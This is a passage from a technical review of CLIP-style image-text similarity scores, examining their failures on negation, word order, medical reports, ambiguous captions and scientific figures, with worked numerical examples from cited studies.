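| The same, with denied findings in training | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Ko and Park's full method | 96.5% | 80.1% |

A model that handles negation should be much better at telling a correct report from one that denies a visible finding than from one that omits it, because the denial is false and the omission is only incomplete. BioViL and BioViL-T did no better with denials than with omissions, and CXR-CLIP scored less than 5 points higher. These models seem to respond to the missing affirmation but make little use of the sentence that denies the finding.

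Training on altered reports raised the first figure to 97%, but Ko and Park suspect the model may have learned a shortcut, recognizing sentences that look inserted, because they produced the training examples with the same procedure as the test. This training brought no improvement in the second comparison, which has no inserted sentence.

Ko and Park's full method did improve it, to 80%. Ordinary CLIP training treats every other report in a batch as a wrong match, even if its text is identical. Their method gave partial credit to reports with similar wording, diagnoses and relations between findings. This gain is smaller than the jump to 97%, but better evidence that the model learned something about X-rays.

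Models also had trouble with normal X-rays. In one test, a model had to find the single normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones. CXR-CLIP succeeded in 0.7% of cases and Ko and Park's own model in 3.1%. After they added 130,000 normal X-rays from another hospital to the training data, the success rate rose above 80%, even with plain CLIP training. It is therefore worth checking which cases a medical scoring model was trained on, including healthy ones, before choosing it.

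A smaller study suggests that the text encoder is part of the problem. *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) tested the CLIP model from Stanford's CheXagent project with 99 prompts describing fluid around the lung as present or absent. For each prompt, the model picked ten X-rays from a set of 70, half of which showed fluid. It often picked X-rays with fluid for prompts that described fluid as absent.

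They then retrained only the text encoder, on 230 images. The better of two methods raised accuracy on prompts with a denial by nearly 15% but slightly lowered it on positive prompts. Since the image encoder didn't change, its embeddings must already have contained some of the information needed to tell the two groups apart. But the test set was very small and covered only one disease, so the result provides little evidence about negation in full reports.

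Erez and colleagues' results are larger but harder to interpret. For queries such as "edema and no consolidation", 80% of CXR-CLIP's top results were wrong, but only 2.7% showed both findings. The other 77% or so had no confirmed edema. The 2.7% figure doesn't prove that the model handles the word "no" correctly, because it excludes X-rays that show consolidation without edema. The model may have retrieved many of those just because the query mentions consolidation.

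About 12% of all labels in the full MIMIC-CXR collection are positive, so a random image would show a given finding roughly one time in eight. Ordinary CLIP's 15% on these queries may therefore be little better than chance.

Fine-tuning on labelled findings raised CXR-CLIP's result from 20% to 42%, and the improvement held up when the wording changed to "an image with A but without B". But these figures are based on counting a finding as absent whenever the report doesn't affirm it, and 81% of the labels are missing because the reports don't mention the finding. When Erez and colleagues counted a finding as absent only if the report explicitly denied it, the results fell to 5.3% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after. The true performance probably lies between the two sets of figures, since radiologists don't list everything they didn't see.

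When CLIP scores are used to filter image-report pairs, it is safest to assume that a report with one finding reversed will score about as high as the correct report. The scores can be used to remove a knee X-ray paired with a chest report, but not to check whether a chest report's findings are correct.

### Disease names and appearance

For many medical terms, a general text encoder's output also contains little information about what the disease looks like. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this for seven kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma and ordinary moles. It compared how similar each pair of names is, as measured by CLIP's text encoder, with how similar the images of the two kinds are. The Spearman correlation was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 21 pairs. For five stages of a retinal disease, with names such as "mild" and "severe", the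 correlation was 0.59.

Replacing each name with a short GPT-5-written description of color, texture and location raised the correlations to 0.65 and 0.86. This fits the earlier results for rare entities, where a description often helped more than a bare name.

The test compares texts with texts and images with images, so it doesn't measure CLIP scores, but it does suggest why a score for "dermatofibroma" may be a poor indication of whether a photograph shows one. Adding a description to the caption could make the score more informative. However, every melanoma caption would include the same description of a typical melanoma, so an unusual melanoma could score low and a mole that resembles the description could score high.

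### Scientific figures and rising averages

Captions in research papers often make sense only together with the article. "Figure 3: Ablation study results" may be correct, but it doesn't describe anything in the picture. In *S1-MMAlign*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL to rewrite the captions of 15.5 million figures from 2.5 million papers. They gave the model each figure with the paper's title, its abstract and the passage that refers to the figure. The average caption grew from 267 to 759 characters. *S1-MMAlign* cites an increase of about 18% in the average CLIP score as evidence that the new captions fit the figures better.

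The percentage increase means little because it depends on the model's baseline score. An increase from 0.25 to 0.295 is 18%, but for a model whose scores are all 0.10 higher, the same improvement would be from 0.35 to 0.395, or 13%. The absolute difference of 0.045 is more informative, and it would be easier to judge next to the typical gap between correct and incorrect captions for the same kind of figure.

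A higher average for the same images shows that the new texts are closer to what CLIP associates with the pictures. That is a real change if the old text was "Ablation study results" and the new one mentions a line plot with three curves. But the score can rise even if the new caption describes the curves incorrectly. Suppose that nine out of ten captions gain 0.05 from such descriptions and the tenth loses 0.02 because it contains an invented result. The average still rises by 0.043, and it can't be used to identify the bad caption.

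Some of the increase may also come from style. If words like "plot" and "axis" raise the score with almost any chart, the new captions would score higher even with the wrong figures. One could check this by scoring each new caption against other figures from the same paper. Only a wider gap between the scores for the right and wrong figures would show that the captions have become more specific.

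OpenAI's CLIP models process at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text of 759 characters usually has about twice as many. If Wang and colleagues used one of these models, the score didn't reflect roughly the second half of a typical new caption, so errors there couldn't lower the average.

The captions may also contain statements that can't be checked against the figure, since Qwen3-VL was given the abstract and instructed to explain why a pattern occurs. Such an explanation can be useful for training even if the figure doesn't show it. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on the new captions did better at describing figures and answering scientific questions. This is stronger evidence that the data is useful than the rise in the CLIP score, but it doesn't show how many captions are correct. Someone who knows the field would have to check that by comparing a random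 sample of the old and new captions with their figures.

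## Descriptions with several parts, relations or negation

CLIP scores can be misleading even when a caption contains only common words. If "tree" and "shopping cart" trade places in the caption "the tree is in the shopping cart", the words stay the same but the caption describes a different photograph. A score that depends only on which things a text mentions would be the same for both versions. Researchers call this treating a text as a "bag of words". "A kitchen with no toaster" causes a related problem, because it mentions an object that shouldn't be in the picture.

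### Same words in a different order

The shopping cart example comes from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, a test that four experts wrote by hand. It has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four combinations. Here is an example with invented scores:

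| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| lightbulb among plants | **0.31** | 0.32 |
| plants inside a lightbulb | 0.27 | **0.30** |

Thrush and colleagues compute three scores from such a table. An item passes the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. This item fails because the image of the lightbulb among plants scores higher with the wrong caption. An item passes the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image. This item also fails that test, because the caption in the right-hand column scores higher with the wrong image. An item passes the group score only if it passes both the text and image scores.

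Random similarity scores would pass the text score a quarter of the time and the image score equally often, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. To pass the group score, the two correct pairs must have the two highest of the four similarity scores, which happens by chance one time in six, or 16.7%.

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022, including CLIP, did much better than chance. On the lightbulb item, every model failed except one version of ViLLA, which passed by 0.00013. People did far better, with an estimated group score of 85.5%. They saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether the two matched, which is also a filter's task.

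### How the scoring rule understated the models

Many later models also scored below chance on the group score, even though they are useful for other tasks. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the scoring rule is part of the reason. Under their replacement rule, an item passes if the scores of the two correct pairs add up to more than the scores of the two wrong pairs. The lightbulb example then passes, because its correct pairs total 0.61 (0.31 + 0.30) and its wrong pairs total 0.59 (0.32 + 0.27).

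| Model | Group score | Matching by sums |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 13.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |

Much of the increase comes from the easier rule, since the score for random guessing also rises to 50%. A model that reliably got a fifth of the items right and chose at random on the rest would average 60%, the same as CLIP. For the larger SigLIP model, that share is about 39%. These models are only slightly sensitive to word order.

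The sums help because they cancel any advantage that an image has with every text, or a text with every image. Suppose the picture of a lightbulb among plants gets an extra 0.03 with every caption. That bonus appears once in each sum, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but it can make an item fail under the group score. CLIP models do have such biases toward certain images and texts, and negCLIPLoss, described earlier, is meant to remove them.

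Zhu and colleagues also show that a model can be trained on its own matchings until it passes the original group score. They take the items where the two sums differ most, fine-tune the model on those matchings, and repeat with a lower threshold. This raised SigLIP B/16 from 67.0% to 72.5% without labelled answers. They describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as better than human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter rule, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

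All of this depends on knowing that two images and two captions belong together. When Zhu and colleagues removed the grouping and assigned all the captions to all the images at once, SigLIP B/16 fell from 67.0% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on another benchmark, MMVP-VLM. A web filter uses even less information. It has only one cell of the table, the score for a single image and caption, so nothing cancels, and the correct caption for an image may not exist in the collection.

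Winoground tests more than word order. In one item, "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. A low Winoground score therefore doesn't show how CLIP handles an ordinary caption with two parts swapped.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on SugarCrepe, where the model chooses between a correct caption and a fluent wrong one. It was right 80% of the time when the wrong caption replaced something, 73% when it added something and 62% when it swapped two parts. Guessing would give 50%. On artificial scenes with two objects, where the wrong caption swaps their colors or other attributes, CLIP was right 50%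 to 58% of the time.

CLIP also does poorly on positions. In the WhatsUp benchmark, a model chooses among four captions that differ in where they place the objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 31.9% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 26.0% for SigLIP, against 25% for guessing. CLIP often detects a wrong object, sometimes an attribute on the wrong object, and hardly ever a reversal of left and right.

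### Captions that say what is absent

Results on negation are far below chance. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model picks one of four captions for an image. The correct caption may state what is present ("This image includes A"), what is absent ("This image does not include B"), or both. A language model rewrote the captions to sound natural.

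*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the questions made from two collections of everyday photographs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Correct caption states | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| what is present | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| what is present and what is absent | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| only what is absent | 6.8% | 3.3% |

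The last row shows what we would expect from a model that ignores "not". If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, such a model gives a low score to the correct caption, "This image does not include a cat", because the caption mentions only something absent. It gives a high score to the false caption "This image does not include a dog" because the dog is in the photograph. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake.

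Larger and newer models have not handled negation much better. Alhamoud and colleagues saw no improvement from larger CLIP models, from SigLIP or from AIMV2, a newer model from Apple. In the November 2026 results of Pokhrel and colleagues, a large SigLIP 2 model answered 25.1% of the COCO questions correctly, no better than guessing. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that 20 multimodal language models also did substantially worse on negated questions than on the originals.

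Negation does less damage when the rest of a caption identifies the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues added statements such as "There is no x in the image" to ordinary COCO captions and used them as search queries. The share of searches with the right image in the first five results fell from 54.8% to 48.0%. The model could still use the original caption to find the picture, and the added statement contained only one misleading word.

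### Scoring the denied object separately

Pokhrel and colleagues get much better results from the same encoders by splitting each caption before CLIP scores it. A small program separates what the caption affirms from what it denies. CLIP then scores only affirmative texts, such as "a kitchen" and "a photo of a toaster", and a formula combines the scores.

For a caption that only denies something, the formula reflects the evidence for the object around a reference value c:

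score = 2c − evidence.

The reference, c, is the point at which the object is equally likely to be present or absent. Pokhrel and colleagues estimated it from at most 300,000 web images, using an object detector. In an invented example where c is 0.22, "no toaster" gets 0.17 if the evidence for a toaster is 0.27, but 0.26 if the evidence is only 0.18. A strong match with the denied object now counts against the caption.

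This method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the COCO questions from 39.3% to 70.3%. Accuracy reached 78.7% when the method also used the competing captions to set its reference. A filter has no competing captions, so 70.3% is the more relevant figure, though it still measures a choice among four captions. Pokhrel and colleagues didn't test whether a fixed cutoff on the new score separates true captions from false ones.

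For mixed captions, the correction is also small compared with the cutoff. The formula adds 0.3 times the difference between the reference and the evidence, or less if the affirmed part matches poorly. With the invented values above, a visible toaster would lower the score of "a kitchen with no toaster" by at most 0.015. That can change which of two kitchen images ranks first, but a false caption that scores well above the cutoff would still pass.

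The method also works mainly for objects. For captions that only say what is absent, its evidence covers the 80 object categories in COCO. Finding a bowl and a fruit doesn't show whether the fruit is in the bowl, and weak evidence for a toaster may only mean that the toaster is small or partly hidden.

### Is the problem in the geometry?

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training can fix these failures, because single vectors compared by cosine can't represent everything that a caption may say. They set out four conditions for an ideal model:

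- **Basic content:** a picture of a dog scores higher with "dog" than with "cat", a picture of two things scores higher with either name than with a third, and pictures of the same thing in different colors are more alike than pictures of different things.
- **Attributes:** a picture of a red car is closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is, and a picture with a red car and a black ball has a different vector from one with a black car and a red ball.
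- **Positions:** pictures with the same objects in different places have different vectors, and sharing an arrangement makes pictures more alike.
- **Negation:** "not a chair" is less similar to "chair" than to any other text, a picture of a chair scores lower with "not a chair" than with another text, and "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more alike than "chair" and "penguin".

They claim to prove that a model that meets the condition on basic content can't meet any of the other three. The argument about attributes begins with a picture of a car and a ball. Its vector u should be close to the vectors for a car and for a ball, and far from those for everything else. Kang and colleagues therefore choose the u that makes this sum as large as possible:

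u · (v_car + v_ball − sum of all other object vectors).

Adding and subtracting v_car and v_ball turns this into

u · (2v_car + 2v_ball − sum of all object vectors).

They assume that the vectors of all objects cancel out, so the last sum is about zero. The best u then points in the direction of v_car + v_ball.

Next come the colors. A red car must stay close to a car in general and move toward the word "red". Kang and colleagues write its vector as (1 − δ)v_car + p·t_red, where δ is small, t_red is the vector of the word and p is the size of the shift. They choose objects that are equally related to both colors, so the shift for "red" is the same for the car and the ball. The shift for "black" has size q. Adding the two objects gives, apart from the length,

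red car and black ball: (1 − δ)(v_car + v_ball) + p·t_red + q·t_black,

black car and red ball: (1 − δ)(v_car + v_ball) + q·t_black + p·t_red.

The two sums are the same. The two pictures would have one vector, and no caption could score differently with them.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on putting every picture at exactly the position that maximizes the chosen sum. The condition on basic content only requires some cosines to be higher than others, and many positions satisfy that. The assumption that all object vectors cancel matters less, because any remainder would be the same for both pictures.

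A small change avoids the contradiction. The vectors for the picture of the red car and black ball and for its caption shift slightly, so that each has a component of 0.1 along a direction w at right angles to all the vectors above. The vectors for the other picture and its caption shift the opposite way, so that each has a component of −0.1. The two pictures still have a cosine of 0.98 with each other, so both remain close to "car" and "ball". But each now scores 0.02 higher with its own caption than with the swapped one. At CLIP's maximum scale factor of 100, that difference gives the correct caption a share of 88%.

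Kang and colleagues considered deviations from their formula by adding random noise to the vectors, and the two pictures still had a cosine of about 1. But their condition requires only a cosine below 1, and a trained model's deviations don't have to be random.

The argument about negation has the same weakness. Maximizing a similar sum puts "not a chair" exactly opposite "chair", and "not a penguin" exactly opposite "penguin". Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the two negated texts are no more alike than "chair" and "penguin" are. This violates the last part of the condition. But suppose that all negated texts share an extra direction n:

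"not a chair" = 0.71 · (n − v_chair), "not a penguin" = 0.71 · (n − v_penguin).

If "chair", "penguin" and n are at right angles to one another, the cosine between "chair" and "penguin" is 0, and the cosine between "not a chair" and "not a penguin" is 0.5. "Not a chair" has a cosine of −0.71 with "chair" and 0 with "penguin". These texts meet every part of the condition on negation.

These examples show that the proof rules out only one way of arranging the vectors, not all CLIP-like models. Still, 512 numbers may not be enough for every combination of objects, colors, positions and negations, and there may well be a limit for crowded scenes.

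### What the encoders already contain

Koishigarina and colleagues ran a test on real models that bears directly on the proof. If swapping two colors in a picture left its vector unchanged, it would be impossible to determine from the vector which object has which color. They trained linear classifiers on this task, for example to name the color of the cube in a scene with a cube and a sphere. The classifiers were right 96% of the time on new combinations with CLIP's image vectors, and 100% with its text vectors.

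Random guessing among eight colors, which would be right about 12% of the time, is too easy a baseline, because a classifier that knows which two colors are in the scene but not which object has which color would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognize colors without linking them to objects, and classifiers using those encoders' vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's results are clearly better, but for texts the gap is much smaller than the gap between CLIP and random guessing.

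So the information is in both vectors, but the cosine makes little use of it. Koishigarina and colleagues then left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text vectors by a single matrix A before the comparison:

new score = image vector · (A × text vector).

They trained A on correct captions and on versions with the attributes swapped. On the artificial scenes, accuracy at picking the correct caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95%. At least for attributes in simple scenes, this contradicts Kang and colleagues' view that re-projecting the vectors can't solve the problem.

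Gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. The table compares CLIP ViT-B/32 with and without a matrix trained on COCO captions. The relations column comes from the ARO benchmark, and the last two columns come from the SugarCrepe benchmark.

| | Relations | Replaced part | Swapped parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 80% | 62% |
| CLIP with the matrix | 82% | 82% | 74% |

SugarCrepe and ARO resemble COCO, which probably helped. A matrix trained on web captions from CC3M reached only 68% on swapped parts. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognizing single objects. The image vectors hold less of this information when scenes contain more objects. The accuracy of the color classifiers fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

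The training task explains why the similarity score leaves out much of the information the encoders capture. A training batch almost never contains both "a black car and a red ball" and "a red car and a black ball", so recognizing a car and a ball is nearly always enough to pick the right caption. Ignoring word order therefore adds very little to the training loss, just as ignoring the name of a rare breed does.

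Alhamoud and colleagues suggest a similar cause for CLIP's errors on negation, since web captions rarely mention what is absent. To test this, they used a language model to add true statements about missing objects to the captions in about 10 million image-text pairs. Fine-tuning CLIP on the new captions raised its accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. When the training also included deliberately wrong captions for each image, accuracy reached 54.4%, but ordinary search became slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

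Training therefore explains much of the problem. The evidence for this is good for colors and other attributes in simple scenes, but weaker for negation, where a model with targeted training still got almost half of the questions wrong. The success of Pokhrel and colleagues shows that CLIP can often detect whether a toaster is present. It does not show that CLIP's text vectors contain the meaning of "no", because a separate program handled that word.

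Spatial positions are still the strongest evidence for the geometric view. Kang and colleagues built a score that keeps a separate vector for each word and each image patch, compares every word with every patch, and feeds the resulting grid to a small network. After training on artificial scenes, it scored 62.6% on WhatsUp. CLIP scored 25.5% after fine-tuning on the same scenes, though this seems to have changed only its final layers. Keeping the patches separate helps, but retraining more of CLIP might also have raised its score.

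### Changes that should make no difference

A CLIP score can fail to reflect a change that reverses a caption's meaning, yet shift after one that preserves it. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) made small changes to 190 video search queries by adding punctuation or typing errors, cutting queries down to keywords, or replacing words with synonyms. For each version, they ranked about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type models and compared the result with the original ranking.

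Even adding a period to the end of a query changed the ranking. Synonyms and paraphrases changed it far more, although they were meant to keep the meaning. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords also had a large effect, while shuffling the remaining words had less. This pattern would be expected if the query were treated as a bag of words, where word choice matters more than word order.

Some changes move the text vector further than others, so Tran and Rossetto also computed a measure they call brittleness. It is the logarithm of the change in the ranking divided by the distance the text vector moved, adjusted for how far apart different queries normally are. By this measure, trivial edits such as punctuation were the worst, because they moved the vector very little but changed the results disproportionately.

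Two models were more stable than most. One had extra training on texts with altered characters, and the other used a large language model as its text encoder. The second was also the most tolerant of paraphrases, but it did poorly when queries were cut down to keywords. Alt-text often looks like a list of keywords, so this weakness could matter for a filter.

The study measured rankings, not scores. A ranking of a million frames can change a lot when scores move by only a few thousandths, whereas most pairs in a filter are further than that from the cutoff. Many are still close to it, however. In DataComp's pool, 10% of all pairs have ViT-B/32 scores between 0.281 and 0.300. If those scores are spread evenly, a change in wording that lowered every score by 0.005 would push about 2.6% of the pool below a cutoff of 0.281, which is almost one in eleven of the pairs that the filter would otherwise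 keep.

### What gets past a filter

Filtering captions by score is harder than most of these tests. In SugarCrepe, a model only has to score the correct caption higher than the wrong one, while a filter compares a single caption with a cutoff. A wrong caption that names the right objects will usually score close to the correct one, so the cutoff will rarely fall between them.

The usual error is to accept a false caption. A caption that puts a color on the wrong object, reverses a position or uses "without" falsely tends to pass because everything it mentions is in the picture. The better the rest of the caption fits, the less likely one wrong detail is to bring the score below the cutoff.

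This problem matters more for captions written by a language model than for short alt-text. Alt-text that names a product contains few relations that could be wrong. Generated captions describe colors, positions and actions in full sentences, so they can contain many more errors that a CLIP score won't reveal. A high score for such a caption is reasonable evidence that it names the right main objects, but weak evidence that it describes their arrangement correctly.

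Negation can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a shop lists a sofa as "sofa without cushions". A photograph of the bare sofa matches the text, but one of the same sofa covered in cushions is likely to score higher. If the cutoff falls between the two scores, the filter discards the correct pair and keeps the wrong one. A stricter cutoff would make this worse, so it is safer to separately check captions that contain words like "no" or "without".

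## Ambiguous images and images that contain text

A caption that assigns a color to the wrong object is false and should score low. But for many image-text pairs from the web, even an informed person couldn't say what the right score is, because the image, the text or a name in the text can be read in more than one way. A photograph of a cat may fit "a gray cat", "a cat in a Santa hat" and "a cat on a striped rug" equally well. "A person is walking" fits both a photograph of someone on a rainy street and one of someone on a sunny beach. "Jaguar" can refer to the animal or the car.

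Chun (2025), in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*, argues that more data won't remove this ambiguity. A camera records everything in view, while a writer mentions only a few things, and which things matter depends on the caption's purpose. Each new caption can also match images already in the collection. For example, the caption "photo" is correct for every photograph.

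COCO lists five correct captions for each image and one correct image for each caption. When people checked other likely pairs, they found an average of 17.9 correct captions per image and 8.5 correct images per caption. The true numbers are probably higher, since people checked only pairs that search models had proposed.

As with the chest X-ray reports, search tests that count only the official match as correct make models look worse than they are. In one experiment that Chun describes, people comparing lists of search results much preferred a list in which only the top result was wrong to one in which only the top result was right. A measure based on the top result alone scores the preferred list 0% and the other 100%.

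### What a single vector leaves out

Chun also argues that a single vector can't represent an item with several valid matches. But geometry alone would let one text vector match several pictures at typical CLIP scores, which are around 0.3. If the pictures' vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of the text's cosines with them can't add up to more than 1. A text with a cosine of 1 with the jaguar in the tree would then have to score 0 with the car, but a text could score 0.3 with eleven such pictures at once, because 0.3² is only 0.09.

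The vector can't represent the readings as alternatives. A vector close to both the animal and the car would fit the name "Jaguar", but it would fit "a big cat next to a car" just as well.

Vague captions cause a different problem. Even an ideal model scores "a dog" lower than the correct breed name, so a middling score may mean the caption is vague but correct, or specific but wrong. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes three nearly identical photographs of a train beside a station, with a caption that officially belongs to only one of them. The best position for the caption's vector is then some distance from all three.

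CLIP's training also treats an image's other correct captions in a batch as wrong. Over many batches, though, similar captions are each labeled correct some of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to equally likely captions, so the wrong labels should slow learning more than they distort the final scores.

### Embeddings with a spread

The model in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* is called ProLIP. It represents each image and each text as a bell-shaped cloud of points instead of a single point. Each encoder produces a center μ of length 1 and a variance for each dimension. The sum of the variances, U, is the item's uncertainty. The score of an image v and a text t is

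score = μ_v · μ_t − ½ (U_v + U_t).

Suppose the centers have a cosine of 0.30, and the uncertainties are 0.04 for the image and 0.10 for the text. The score is then 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. This is still one number, and a vague text still gets a lower score with every image. But U is also available separately, so a user can see whether a low score comes from a poor fit or from a vague text.

Training with this score alone didn't always produce sensible uncertainties. The word "photo", for example, didn't reliably get a cloud wide enough to cover all photographs. Chun and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on whether one cloud lies inside another. For clouds with densities p₁ and p₂, they compute

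H = ln ∫ p₁² p₂ − ln ∫ p₁ p₂².

Squaring a density gives more weight to its peak, so H is positive when a narrow cloud p₁ lies inside a wide cloud p₂. The penalty trains the model to make each text's cloud contain the cloud of its image, and to make the cloud of an input with 75% of its content hidden contain the cloud of the complete input.

The trained model was most uncertain about short, general texts such as "screenshot" and "film series", and most certain about texts such as exact addresses. The images it was most uncertain about showed a single object, such as a clock or a book, on a white background. A caption for such an image might name the product, describe its details or repeat the title printed on it. These results are plausible, but they are partly due to the extra penalty, which trains the model to be less certain about texts than about images, and less certain about shortened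 texts than about full ones. ProLIP's uncertainty also differs from disagreement between scoring models, which tends to be greatest for crowded scenes.

ProLIP recognized 67.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 67.2% for a CLIP model trained on the same amount of data, but it was slightly worse at search. Chun, who led the ProLIP work, writes that the gains from probabilistic embeddings are modest and that their practical value is still disputed. *LongProLIP* (2025) adapts the model to longer captions.

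A single cloud also describes "Jaguar" poorly, because a cloud wide enough to cover both the animal and the car covers everything in between. It assigns one uncertainty to the whole input, as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show which part of a picture is ambiguous.

Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlowVLM*, found a way to allow several separate groups of matches. They leave CLIP unchanged and train a second model on its embeddings. This model estimates how common an image embedding v is overall, p(v), and how common it is among images that fit a text t, p(v | t). The ambiguity of the text is

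− average of ln [ p(v | t) / p(v) ],

where the average is over images that fit the text. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which is also what an ideal CLIP score estimates. A text that fits every image equally well has an ambiguity of 0, the highest possible value. With the frequencies from the otterhound example, "a dog" would have −3.9 and "an otterhound" −9.9.

On COCO, CLIP ranked the official image first for 59.8% of the least ambiguous tenth of captions and 30.0% of the most ambiguous tenth. Many of the errors on the most ambiguous captions are probably other pictures that fit the caption, such as a different bathroom. The measure seems to detect vague texts, but Nautiyal and colleagues didn't test it in a filter. At the main setting, which takes 6.6 milliseconds per text, processing a billion texts would take about 76 days on one GPU.

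Replacing CLIP with a multimodal language model doesn't necessarily help. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that such models can give confident answers about visually ambiguous images. The researchers estimate a model's uncertainty by giving it several slightly altered versions of an image and measuring how much its answers vary.

### CLIP and people on the same task

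Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, gave CLIP and people the same matching task. They used videos from head-mounted cameras that 19 young children wore at home. They scored each utterance against one video frame per second with CLIP ViT-B/32 and kept the highest score.

They then selected 732 pairs from across the range of scores. Eighty people saw either one frame with four utterances or one utterance with four frames, and picked the match. The wrong options were drawn at random from the same sample, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

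For pairs with low CLIP scores, people did about as well as guessing. Their accuracy rose gradually with the score and reached 50% at about 0.25. The slope that Tan and colleagues report implies an accuracy of about 28% at a score of 0.20 and 72% at 0.30. CLIP's own accuracy also passed 50% at about 0.25, but it started near 0%, rose steeply in the middle of the range and ended close to 100%.

The difference in shape is not good evidence that CLIP is worse than guessing on some pairs and nearly perfect on others. CLIP picks the option with the highest score, and the curve sorts the questions by the score of the correct option. When that score is very low, one of the three other options nearly always scores higher and CLIP gets the question wrong. When it is very high, CLIP nearly always gets the question right. The curve would still run from 0% to 100% if every pair had a random number instead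 of a CLIP score.

The human curve is more informative because people didn't see the scores. It would be flat if the scores were random, but it rises, starting at scores where CLIP still does worse than chance. CLIP therefore probably scores some good pairs too low, as Tan and colleagues suggest.

Some human errors come from ambiguity, since an utterance such as "Hi baby" could belong to any of the four frames. Longer utterances, such as "Here are your blue shorts with the dinosaurs", tended to get higher CLIP scores, which fits the idea that specific texts score higher. The automatic transcripts also contained many mistakes. Tan and colleagues had first asked people to rate alignment from 1 to 5, but the ratings looked noisy because the meaning of "alignment" was unclear.

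They counted a score of at least 0.24 as high alignment, and 12.6% of utterances reached it. People would find the right match for a pair at that cutoff slightly less than half the time, according to the fitted curve. The cutoff may be good enough to compare families, but reaching it is weak evidence that any single pair is well aligned.

### Sentences with no obvious picture

Experts also disagree when a text describes little that anyone could see. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, which found a correlation of only 0.17 between CLIPScore and expert ratings, used 400 simplified sentences from news, public administration and Wikipedia. An image generator illustrated each sentence in ten styles. One sentence is about never forgetting "the wonderful memories he has given us", which could fit almost any picture or none.

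Four experts rated how well the pictures matched. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.38 on the pictures that all four rated, but only 0.12 on the pictures that at least two rated.

Noisy ratings limit how well any score can correlate with them. If 0.38 is a fair estimate of the ratings' reliability, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.62, the square root of 0.38. If the reliability is 0.12, the limit would be about 0.34. The disagreement explains part of the low correlation, but CLIPScore's correlation is well below either limit.

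### Pictures that show more than the caption mentions

A picture can also contain everything in the text and much more. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* argues that CLIP marks such pictures down, and describes the effect with an approximate formula:

CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) ).

I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v; t) is the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images, one plain and one detailed, show all of them. The plain image, with 5 units in total, gets 4 / √(4 · 5) = 0.89, while the detailed one, with 16, gets 4 / √(4 · 16) = 0.50.

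The paper doesn't derive this formula from CLIP's training, but the formula for an ideal score predicts an effect in the same direction. People are less likely to write just "a dog" under a photograph of a dog in a crowded market than under a portrait of a dog. If they are ten times less likely, the ideal score for the market photograph is 0.023 lower at a scale factor of 100.

The paper's test shows a weaker effect. It compared pictures that people had preferred for a short prompt with more detailed pictures that a newer generator made from an expanded version of the prompt. CLIP gave the detailed picture the higher score in 52.8% of pairs. If CLIP consistently scored detailed pictures lower, this figure would be well below 50%. The extra detail seems to have little effect on CLIP's score, which is still a problem for someone who wants the score to reward detail.

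The proposed remedy is to train on capped scores, so that a picture gets the maximum score once it contains what the text describes. A filter with a cutoff already treats all pairs above the cutoff alike. The risk is greatest when a detailed photograph with a short, correct caption scores just below the cutoff.

### Text inside the picture

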